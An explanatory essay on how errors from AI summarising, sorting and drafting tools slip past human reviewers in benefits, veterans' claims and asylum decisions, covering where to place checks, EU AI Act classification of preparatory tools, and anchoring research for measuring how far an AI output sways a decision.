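# Where errors escape review in multi-stage AI-assisted decisions, and where to place oversight

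## How a case passes through stages, and how an error gets past review

Organisations often make decisions about people in stages. After someone applies for a benefit, arrives at a hospital or comes before a judge, staff or software gather and summarise the records, sort the cases and propose an outcome. An official then decides. AI systems now do much of the work leading up to that decision. In Nevada, a $2.6 million AI tool run by Google reviews the transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and drafts rulings, which a state employee looks over before they become final, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida's lawmakers have included an AI check of eligibility for food assistance in the state's 2027 budget. The article also warns that a slight mismatch between the incomes on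 two application forms can lead eligible people to lose their benefits.

The early steps attract automation because they take most of the time. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said in The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Deciding was one of the quickest parts. So a person may still make the decision while software prepares most of what that person reads, and a mistake in the preparation can reach the outcome without anyone correcting it. Review time is limited, so someone has to choose which steps to spend it on.

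### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical office pays a monthly housing supplement and receives 10,000 applications a month. It pays $250 to people under 65 with a monthly income of up to $1,500, and $400 to people aged 65 or older with a monthly income of up to $2,000. One AI system summarises each applicant's file on a single page. A second sorts the applications and sends 2,000 to be refused without a caseworker reading them. A third drafts decision letters for the other 8,000, and a caseworker signs the letters.

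The office's four *stages* are summarising, sorting, drafting and signing. A stage is a step that changes what anyone knows about a case or what happens to it. An *early output* is whatever a stage before the decision produces. In this office the early outputs are a summary, a sorting label and a draft, but elsewhere they might be a score or a ranking. A *handoff* is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input.

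Ruth Adler, an applicant born on 12 March 1958, is 68 and has an income of $1,400. The scan of her birth certificate is faint, and the summary gives her birth year as 1968, which would make her 58. Her income is below the ordinary limit, so the sorting system lets the application through. The drafting system takes the date from the summary and produces a letter awarding $250. The caseworker compares the draft with the summary and finds that they agree, because both contain the same wrong date. The caseworker signs the letter, and Adler gets $150 a month less than the rules allow her.

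The wrong year is now an *escape*, an error that passes every check and affects the outcome. A *check* is any review, by a person or a machine, that could find and correct an error. Adler's application went through only one check, the caseworker's reading. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of the errors present that it finds and corrects.

An error can get past review even after someone spots it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his records wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and placed the hospital in "Health City". A health service representative said that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but became distracted and saved the original version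 instead of the corrected one. A nurse and the patient found the error later, at a routine blood test.

An office cannot work out a check's catch rate from its ordinary records, because nobody writes down the errors that everybody missed. It can estimate the rate with *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes that testers put into test cases to count how many a check catches. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's watchdog, shows why such tests are needed. It examined software that compiled veterans' blood pressure readings into summary sheets, and found sheets with missing and inaccurate readings. The department's own reviewers had examined some of the same sheets and reported 100% accuracy. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. A few planted wrong readings could have exposed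 the weakness of the internal review much sooner.

An *independent check* is one whose mistakes do not depend on the output it is checking. Comparing Adler's draft with her summary is not an independent check. Having a clerk read the birth certificate without seeing the summary, and type in the date for comparison, is much closer to one.

### Three ways past the reviewer

Adler's wrong year could reach the letter by three routes, and each needs a different remedy.

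A reviewer may look at the evidence and still miss the error because an earlier output has influenced how they read it. Suppose the caseworker does open the certificate on the screen. The third digit of the year could be a 5 or a 6, and a caseworker who has just read 1968 twice takes it for a 6.

An error can also get past review because the reviewer no longer has the material that would reveal it. If the office's software forwards only the summary and the draft, the certificate stays in an archive and the caseworker sees nothing that contradicts the 1968 date. More time or greater care would not help the caseworker find the error. Someone would have to give the caseworker the certificate, or check the date at an earlier stage, while the certificate is still available.

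The case may also never reach a reviewer. Suppose Adler's income is $1,800. At 68 she is within the limit, but at 58 she is over it, and the sorting system puts her application among the 2,000 refusals, where the quality of the caseworkers doesn't affect the outcome. This is called *screening out*, which means ending or setting aside a case at an early stage so that later stages never examine it.

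The VA has had cases of this last kind in its pension automation, which extracts data from claims for burial costs and applies fixed rules to them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined a sample of 150 claims and estimated that, among 12,500 completed in about fifteen months, the system had wrongly refused around 4,000 requests for the cost of transporting the veteran's remains. Under the department's policy, those requests should have gone to a claims processor, but the law had changed and the software had no rule for handing them over. The department later corrected these refusals and paid. In about 1,300 other claims, it did not pay the transport costs, about $743,000 in total, until the inspectors' review.

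Screening can also favour the applicant. When survivors claim compensation for a veteran's service-related death, the department's system may grant the claim without human involvement, but it sends any claim it cannot grant to staff, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The cases nobody reads are therefore grants, so the typical unseen error is a payment to someone who does not qualify. The invented office does the reverse, so its unseen errors harm people who qualify.

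### Anchoring, justified reliance and automation bias

A reviewer who agrees with a machine may be doing one of several things, and only some of them are faults.

*Anchoring* is giving the first information seen more weight than its reliability warrants. For example, a caseworker has to estimate a self-employed applicant's income from a year of bank statements, and the summary gives $1,900. Even after working through the statements, the caseworker arrives at $1,750, while colleagues who never saw the summary arrive at about $1,500. Researchers measure anchoring with comparisons like this one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a similar shift towards the AI system's predictions, which was stronger under time pressure.

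*Justified reliance* is following an early output to the degree that its accuracy warrants. If an audit shows that the summaries give the employer's name correctly in 998 files out of 1,000, a caseworker who accepts the name without opening the payslip is using time well, and is justified even when the name turns out to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, rejecting good advice is also a failure. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the system, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to disregard accurate advice.

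*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output, or the lack of one, instead of examining the case oneself. The office's software normally flags missing documents, so when no flag appears on one file, the caseworker signs it without checking and misses that the tenancy agreement is absent. Researchers call this an omission error; acting on a machine's wrong advice is a commission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both, with evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis. Automation bias differs from anchoring, in which the reviewer does examine the case and might do better by forming a view before seeing the machine's output. A reviewer with automation bias first needs a reason to examine the case at all.

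### The claim under test and its rival

If errors slip past the last reviewer in these ways, it seems to follow that review is worth most at early, lightly checked stages. Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*, make a version of this argument for the labelling of AI training data, where software proposes labels, a person corrects them and a reviewer approves the result. All of them work at Centific, a company in that business. They also show when the argument fails. Write *e* for the share of proposed labels that are wrong, *a* for the annotator's catch rate and *r* for the reviewer's. The share still wrong at the end is

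*e* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*).

If 10% of cases start out wrong and two people each catch half of the errors that reach them, 2.5% of cases are still wrong at the end. A third check that also catches half lowers this to 1.25%. If that check catches the same share of errors early or late, its position doesn't change how many errors remain, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Its position does change how much work people waste on faulty cases.

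The formula assumes that every case passes through every check, but in the benefits office, refused cases don't reach the signature. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 summaries contain a wrong date that would change the outcome, 60 in refused cases and 240 in cases that go on to drafting. A single check that catches half the errors that reach it will catch 150 if it comes straight after the summary. At the signature, only 240 errors reach it and it catches 120, so 180 escape instead of 150. The formula also assumes that each catch rate is fixed, but a reviewer who has been swayed by the summary, or who no longer sees the certificate, catches a smaller share of errors.

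The claim therefore rests on several premises. Early errors must affect the outcome, and later checks must miss many of them or not cover them at all. Someone at the early stage must be able to recognise the error from the material available there. The existing checks at that stage must be light, or a new one will mostly repeat them. For the new check to save money as well as prevent errors, a late correction must cost more than an early one.

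None of these holds everywhere. In the case of the faulty blood pressure sheets, inspectors found inaccurate determinations in 16 of the 60 claims they reviewed. They attributed these mainly to the guidance staff had received, and staff still had a duty to search the full file, so the case doesn't prove that early errors carry through. The usual support for the claim about cost is a rule of thumb from software engineering that faults become far more expensive to fix the longer they remain. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested it on 171 projects and found that later fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort. All the projects used the same closely monitored development method, and the study measured programmers' time, which leaves out the months an applicant may spend without money. Still, the rule needs checking in a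 benefits office before anyone applies it there. Kothari and colleagues also say that, in their own field, they have not run the experiment that would put identical checks at different stages, and know of no one who has.

The premise about light checking has better support, at least at the VA. The department's quality reviewers used a less rigorous checklist for automated death-benefit decisions than for decisions by staff. The inspectors estimated that in at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions, the decision or its letter had a legal or procedural deficiency. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% led to improper payments.

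The rival view is that the final decision-maker is the best check, because that person has the most information. Kothari and colleagues concede that a check after the last review can draw on the whole history of a case. Lawmakers also tend toward this view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regime relies on, including Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act. When lawmakers asked about automated denials, a VA official named Devlin reassured them that "our people are making the decisions," according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. But VA employees said in Hogan (2026), *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that mistakes by an automated claims tool can delay or deny benefits.

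There is good evidence that a final decision-maker can catch a machine's error. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The workers had heard the calls themselves and could open the county's records, so they had independent reasons to doubt a score.

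A final reviewer who has too little time for each case can miss errors, with or without AI. VA officials regard the senior employee who authorises a disability decision as the last line of defence. One such employee in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, averaging 4.7 minutes each compared with about 21 nationally, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025). Inspectors checked 32 of the employee's decisions from one six-month period and found at least one error in 27, though some errors were procedural and did not directly affect benefits. The employee had access to the files, but the inspectors concluded that some errors probably got through because nobody had opened those files.

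## Listing the stages and what each can do to a case

A list of stages helps someone place checks only if it records what happens to a case in practice, which can differ from the procedure manual. An ordinary process chart would have shown the senior VA employee in Philadelphia as a box marked "authorisation", but not how little time each claim got.

One way to make the list is to trace a few dozen finished cases, including refusals, back from their outcomes, noting at each handoff what the next person or system received and what was not passed on. System logs are useful if they record which documents staff opened and for how long. Manuals are less reliable. A list of the stages of the VA's burial claims based on its policy would have included a human check that the software skipped.

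### What to record

The first entry for each stage is what it does to a case. Extracting, summarising, scoring and drafting change what the next person knows. Extraction copies facts such as a birth date, sometimes wrongly. A summary can also leave facts out, a score reduces a file to a number, and a draft supplies the wording of a decision and often the decision itself. Other stages, such as screening out, change where the case goes. Ranking affects how long it waits, and routing determines who handles it. Deciding settles the outcome, and acting carries it out, for instance by starting a payment.

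One system may do several of these things, and its name may describe only the mildest. If a "sorting tool" sends people refusals, its entry should list both screening out and deciding.

The next entry is whether the original material stays in view. A document that staff have to request from an archive does not count as in view, because few people will request it unless they already suspect a mistake. The entry after that is who looks at the stage's output, and for how many minutes. The office should measure the minutes, because a job description that has an officer review every case does not show whether each review takes twenty minutes or two.

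It also matters whether the next person knows that AI produced the output and what the AI based it on. A caseworker may mistake an unlabelled summary for a colleague's careful reading. Someone who doesn't know that the draft was based on the summary may take the agreement between the two as confirmation, as Adler's caseworker did.

The last entry is whether anyone can undo the effect. Correcting a record is often easy, but it doesn't give back the time an applicant spent without money.

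Suppose a caseworker in the invented benefits office spends six minutes on each letter. Sorting has two rows because it affects some applicants differently from others.

| Stage | What it does | Original in view? | Who looks, and for how long | Does the next person know AI was used? | Can the effect be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising (10,000 files) | Extracts and summarises | Yes, the software reads the full file | Nobody | No, the page has no label | Yes, until someone relies on it |
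| Sorting: 8,000 passed on | Routes | No, only the summary | Nobody | Yes | Yes, before signing |
| Sorting: 2,000 refused | Screens out and decides | No, only the summary | Nobody | No next person; the refusal letter does not mention AI | Only if the applicant appeals, and the months without money remain |
| Drafting (8,000 letters) | Drafts the letter and sets the amount | No, only the summary | Nobody before signing | Yes, but not that its facts come from the summary | Yes, before signing |
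| Signing (8,000 letters) | Decides, and starts the payment | In the archive, not on the screen | A caseworker, 6 minutes | The applicant is not told | Partly, by back payment if someone finds the error |

The office spends 800 hours a month on review, all of it at the stage in the last row. By then, the birth certificate has been out of view for three stages. Nobody compares any output with the original file or looks at the 2,000 refusals. Describing the office as one where "a caseworker signs every award" makes both gaps easy to miss.

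### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has tested two AI tools on asylum claims. One uses a large language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the ministry's policy notes on the applicant's country. An official still decides each claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both tools between May and December 2024 and supplies most of the entries for a stage table. It does not cover what applicants know, but according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event page from the London university SOAS, they do not learn when officials use the tools in their cases.

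| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Extracts and summarises | Searches and summarises |
| Original in view? | The official still has the transcript, but the summary does not show where each point comes from | The tool gives references, and the official has to open the full note |
| Who looks? | In the pilot, a technical specialist, then the official | The official who asked the question |
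| Minutes | About 49 on the transcript, instead of about 72 | 37 fewer on research |
| Who knows AI was used? | The official, but not the applicant | The official, but not the applicant |
| Can the effect be undone? | Before the decision, yes; a wrong refusal may lead to removal from the country | The same |

Staff in two decision-making units tested the summaries over two eight-week periods. In the first, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them; in the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Together they logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without. In two other units, 50 officials tested the search assistant on 270 cases, and 30 worked without it on 214. The ministry picked units that were available, so they may not resemble the rest of the service. The participants also logged their own cases.

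Officials with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on the transcripts on average. The search assistant saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when officials wrote the decision.

Technical specialists read every summary before an official saw it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The figure covers only faults the specialists noticed, so the true share may be higher. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a British campaign group, raises the question of how the faults were spread across nationalities and languages, but the evaluation gives no breakdown.

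The removals also limit what the pilot can show about decisions. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, upheld similar proportions, and traced none of the failures to the summarisation tool. This is reassuring about summaries that have already passed a specialist, but it is little evidence of what officials would do with the 9% that were removed, because officials never received those summaries. The evaluation does not report how many decisions the reviewers sampled.

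The time specialists spend checking summaries also reduces the savings. Out of 100 transcripts, 91 summaries reach an official and save 23 minutes each, for a total of 2,093 minutes. If a specialist needs more than about 21 minutes to check each of the 100 summaries, the tool uses more staff time than it saves. The evaluation does not report how long the specialists took. A full rollout without their check would keep the savings, but the ministry did not test that process.

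Users' opinions are weaker evidence. After the first period, 26 of the 60 officials answered a survey. Most said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. In 11 later interviews, nobody thought the summary had influenced their decision, though people can be poor judges of what influences them.

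The Home Office had not yet put the summarisation tool into operational use when it answered a parliamentary question in 2026 (*Asylum*). The search assistant is already available to all asylum decision-makers, according to the Open Rights Group. Outsiders have little to go on beyond the published evaluation. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry could withhold further information that a requester had sought about it. A June 2026 Open Rights Group briefing calls for an independent investigation by the borders and immigration inspectorate, and for detailed guidance to caseworkers before any future version goes into use.

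### Which stages the law counts

Legal duties often depend on whether a stage counts as part of the decision or as preparation for it. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including accuracy and human oversight. Its Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and helping to examine asylum claims. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have one of these uses but do not materially influence the outcome.

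A system can qualify in any of four ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
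- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating an application.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that predicts which applicants will commit fraud is therefore high-risk even if its makers call it preparatory. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, as long as nobody uses the groups to predict or judge anything about them.

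The boundaries are still provisional. After missing a deadline in February 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

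The duties themselves will also start later than planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than the original date, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Public authorities may have longer for systems already in use. The European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for systems intended for public authorities.

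The draft's examples resemble the invented office. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, if it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. It would also exempt a chatbot that tells the handler an applicant's age. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's claim would be high-risk. A tool that flags applications for a fraud investigation would also be high-risk even though a person takes over after the flag, because adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a tool.

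The office's summariser might qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess connected systems as a whole when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. The summary feeds both the sorting and the drafting systems, so in the EU the three together would very probably be high-risk, and the summariser would lose its exemption.

The UK is outside the EU, but the draft's asylum examples describe tools much like the Home Office's. A neutral interview summary counts as preparatory unless the system assesses the applicant's credibility, links the statements to the legal test or adds something the applicant never said. But the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a summariser that drops a fact by mistake could still count as preparatory. A policy search that returns general references also looks preparatory, while one that tailors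 its answer to the claim the official is handling is closer to the high-risk chatbot.

The Court of Justice had already taken a different approach under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that its clients made the decisions.

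The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, the agency would not have to explain it because the agency had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it, leaving people without an explanation. The judges sent the case back to Germany, where, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the national court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal.

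The difference matters for a stage table. Under Article 6(3), a stage's status depends largely on what the provider designed it to do, while in SCHUFA it depended on what the next organisation did with the output. The two rules often give the same result for scores, since a credit score profiles people and so cannot qualify for the exemption. They could give different results for drafts and summaries, which the court did not consider. If the office's caseworkers signed nearly every draft unchanged, an applicant in the EU could argue that the software had set the amount. The office would answer that a person had decided, and the dispute would then be about what the caseworker did in those six minutes.

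American regulators have limited what one kind of early stage may do. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) created a class of medical device for software that analyses scans and alerts chosen clinicians to urgent ones. By definition, such software does not remove a scan from the reading queue or point to a place on the image. The normal reading remains the default for every patient, so if the software misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan, though perhaps later than with an alert.

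Delay is still a risk, including for other patients. The FDA recognised that moving some scans forward may push others back, and that clinicians might use the alerts in place of a diagnosis. Manufacturers must therefore test whether the software improves triage, for example by shortening the time to review, and report how it performs on important groups of patients. They must also describe when it may fail.

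A benefits office could adopt the same limit. The sorting system would set the order in which caseworkers read applications, but could not refuse anyone. At six minutes each, reading the other 2,000 would add 200 hours a month, a quarter of what the office spends now. Reading only a sample of the refusals would take less time, but most applicants in that group would get no review.

### Should preparatory tools carry lighter duties?

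The argument for lighter duties is that they should be proportionate to what a tool does. A translation tool or a document index does not decide anything, and full high-risk duties might lead an office to do without it. Staff would then work unaided and make errors of their own. The Home Office describes reading long transcripts as mentally demanding. If the pilots' savings held up, officials could spend the time on the parts of a claim that need judgement. The FDA made a similar case when it put triage software in a lower device class, saying that lighter regulation would help patients get access to useful devices. A later petition asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, from premarket notification under certain conditions.

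Providers of exempt systems in the EU still have some obligations. They must document why the exemption applies and register the system in a public database. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that they also risk penalties for getting the classification wrong. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

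The first objection to the exemption is that the provider assesses whether it applies and has a commercial interest in the answer. The provider knows what it built the tool for, but may not know how long a caseworker spends on each case. Once the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the organisation using the system has to meet the high-risk duties.

Treating summaries like indexes is also open to objection. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, both Home Office tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker". An official can read a summary instead of the transcript that an index would lead them to, and nothing on the page shows when the summary has omitted something.

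How much a summary can affect a case depends largely on whether people still read the originals. The Commission's exemption for medical summaries assumes that they do, but people who are told to review a report may not review it well. The evidence on how people check summaries is mixed, and a separate section covers it. Officials in the Home Office pilot may have read the transcripts faster because they knew from the summary what to look for, or because they skipped passages that it seemed to cover. The pilot's time logs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

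Lighter duties are easier to defend for an index, or for a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements, because the official has the source in front of them and can see when the tool is wrong. For summaries, lighter duties are reasonable only where the office can show that staff open and use the originals. The office can check this in its own logs. If caseworkers open the birth certificate in one case out of fifty, the summary is in practice the evidence in the other forty-nine. The office then needs to check the summary as evidence, even if the provider has lawfully registered the tool as preparatory.

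## Measuring how far an early output pulls the later decision

Access logs can show whether a caseworker opened the birth certificate, but not whether the summary changed the decision. To find that out, an office has to compare the decisions of people who saw one output with those of people who saw a different one or none. Psychologists have made comparisons like this for fifty years, mostly by showing people numbers.

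The best-known example comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

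People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the full product from that result.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. Another theory, numeric priming, is that seeing a number brings nearby numbers to mind. If priming fully explained anchoring, an anchor should affect any estimate that follows it. But *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) cites an experiment in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg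 Gate had much less influence on estimates of its width.

Two other theories have more support today. Under *selective accessibility*, people consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. Under *scale distortion*, their view of the case stays the same and the anchor changes only the number they use to express it. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) conclude that the evidence favours neither theory.

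The theories suggest different remedies. A caseworker who has read that an applicant earns $1,900 may notice the deposits that fit this figure and overlook the ones that don't. Looking for contrary evidence could then help. It would do little if the caseworker has understood the bank statements and only the final number is off. An office can measure the effect without knowing which theory is correct.

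### Estimates of quantities

When two groups see different numbers, the *anchoring index* gives the size of the effect:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel experiment, calculated with medians instead of means, is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges considered a demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. The sentences differed by almost 8 months, so the index is again about 0.36. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

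The choice of anchors affects the index. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates to keep both plausible. Their version of the index uses medians, which limits the effect of a few wild guesses, and it averaged 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online forecasting experiment, found a higher average of 0.61, probably because its anchors contained real information about past values.

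*Weight of advice* measures how far one person moves after seeing an output:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker writes down an estimate of $1,500 from the bank statements, then opens the summary, sees $1,900 and changes it to $1,750. The weight given to the summary is 250 ÷ 400, or about 0.63. It would be 0 if the caseworker had ignored the summary and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

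The measure breaks down when the two starting figures are close. If the caseworker's first estimate is $1,890, rounding it to $1,900 counts as total acceptance, and if it is already $1,900, the weight cannot be calculated. Researchers can avoid this by fitting one set of weights to many estimates, which gives more influence to the cases with larger gaps. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used this method for forecasts made by participants who saw two AI recommendations. They put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on a company's AI system and 0.28 on a personal AI assistant.

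Weight of advice also requires an estimate the person made before seeing the advice, which most offices don't collect. Asking for one changes the process, and a later section discusses whether the person or the AI should judge first.

A high weight is not necessarily a fault. Suppose caseworkers' unaided estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of $200 and the summaries have one of $100. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives the summary a weight of

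200² ÷ (200² + 100²) = 0.8.

The caseworker above gave the summary a weight of 0.63, which was too low. If the summary's typical error were $400, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.63 would be far too high.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Most decisions in the invented benefits office have no halfway point. For example, an applicant's income is either within the limit or over it. For these decisions, *pull* is the rate at which people choose an answer when the output shows that answer, minus the rate at which they choose it when they see no output. The office should measure pull separately for right and wrong outputs, because in a combined average, small benefits from many right outputs can hide a large harm from fewer wrong ones.

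Suppose caseworkers decide whether self-employed applicants are within the limit, sometimes with a label from the sorting system.

| What the caseworker sees | Right decisions | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | |
| A right label | 90% | 10 points towards the right answer |
| A wrong label | 52% | 28 points towards the wrong answer |

If *p* is the share of labels that are right, showing them changes accuracy by 10*p* − 28(1 − *p*) points. The change is zero when *p* is 28 ÷ 38, or about 74%. If 90% of the labels are right, the office gains 6.2 points. If 70% are right, it loses 1.4 points and would do better to hide the labels.

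The break-even accuracy rises if the errors that wrong labels cause do more damage than the errors that right labels prevent. If the errors they cause are twice as harmful, the labels have to be right about 85% of the time. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a similar calculation for each case, with the system offering a recommendation only when the estimated benefit to that person's decision outweighs the drawbacks.

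A pull of 28 for wrong labels against 10 for right ones doesn't prove that caseworkers trust the system too much. A right label can only help in the 20% of cases that caseworkers would have got wrong, and in the example it corrects half of them. A wrong label can do damage in the other 80%, and it turns about a third of those into errors. Caseworkers are therefore already following right labels more readily than wrong ones.

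The comparison also has to be between similar cases, because software often fails on files that people find hard too, such as faint scans. If unaided caseworkers get only 60% right on the files where the label is wrong, the pull of a wrong label is 8 points, not 28, and the break-even falls to 44%. An office that used the overall 80% as its baseline would blame the label for errors its staff would have made anyway.

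### Withholding, varying and seeding

The most direct way to measure pull is to withhold the output at random. The system labels every case and stores the label, but hides some labels from caseworkers. An auditor who hasn't seen the labels later works out the right answers. The office can then compare, for each kind of label, how caseworkers decided when they saw it and when it was hidden.

The cases in which the label is withheld have to be chosen at random. If the system withheld its least certain labels, the comparison would mix the effect of the label with the difficulty of the case. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system gives advice on six of eight tasks. The experiment picks the two tasks without advice at random for a related reason, which is that users might otherwise be responding to the particular rule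 for withholding advice. It also points to a complication for offices, since people may treat advice differently once they know that the system sometimes gives none.

Wrong outputs are rare in a good system, so this test needs many cases. In the example, about 40 wrong labels in each group would give the office an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 28 points. If 5% of labels are wrong, the office needs about 800 cases with the label hidden and 800 with it shown, and the auditor has to examine all 1,600 because nobody knows beforehand which labels are wrong. It is simpler to withhold the whole tool. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a large language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Such a trial shows whether access helps overall, but it does not separate the effects of right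 and wrong answers.

Withholding a tool's output on live cases is defensible when the office doesn't know whether the tool helps and the process without it meets the usual standard. It is much harder to defend withholding a warning that protects someone from immediate harm, such as an alert about a possible stroke. An office can reduce the risk by revealing the hidden label after the caseworker has recorded a decision but before the letter goes out. The office uses the recorded decision for the measurement, and the applicant still benefits from the label.

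Another test is to *vary the output* by showing different people different versions for the same case. In the study of judges, some saw a demand of 34 months and others a demand of 12. In a live case, every version has to be true. An office can change the order of the facts in a summary, or show an income as a range instead of a single figure, but it can't show a caseworker an income it knows to be false. To test false figures, it needs closed or invented cases, where nobody's money is at stake.

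Much of the evidence from studies that vary the early output comes from law. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (the gap between two group averages in standard deviations), was 0.58 when one group had seen an anchor and the other had not, and 0.91 when the groups had seen different anchors. Studies with small or null results may have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 0.40 and 0.62.

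Expertise gave little protection. In the studies that included a group without an anchor, the effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance, so an office can't assume that its senior staff are immune. But the participants decided mock cases, and the anchors were things like a claimant's demand or a legal cap on damages. The studies didn't measure how strongly an AI system's figure would sway them.

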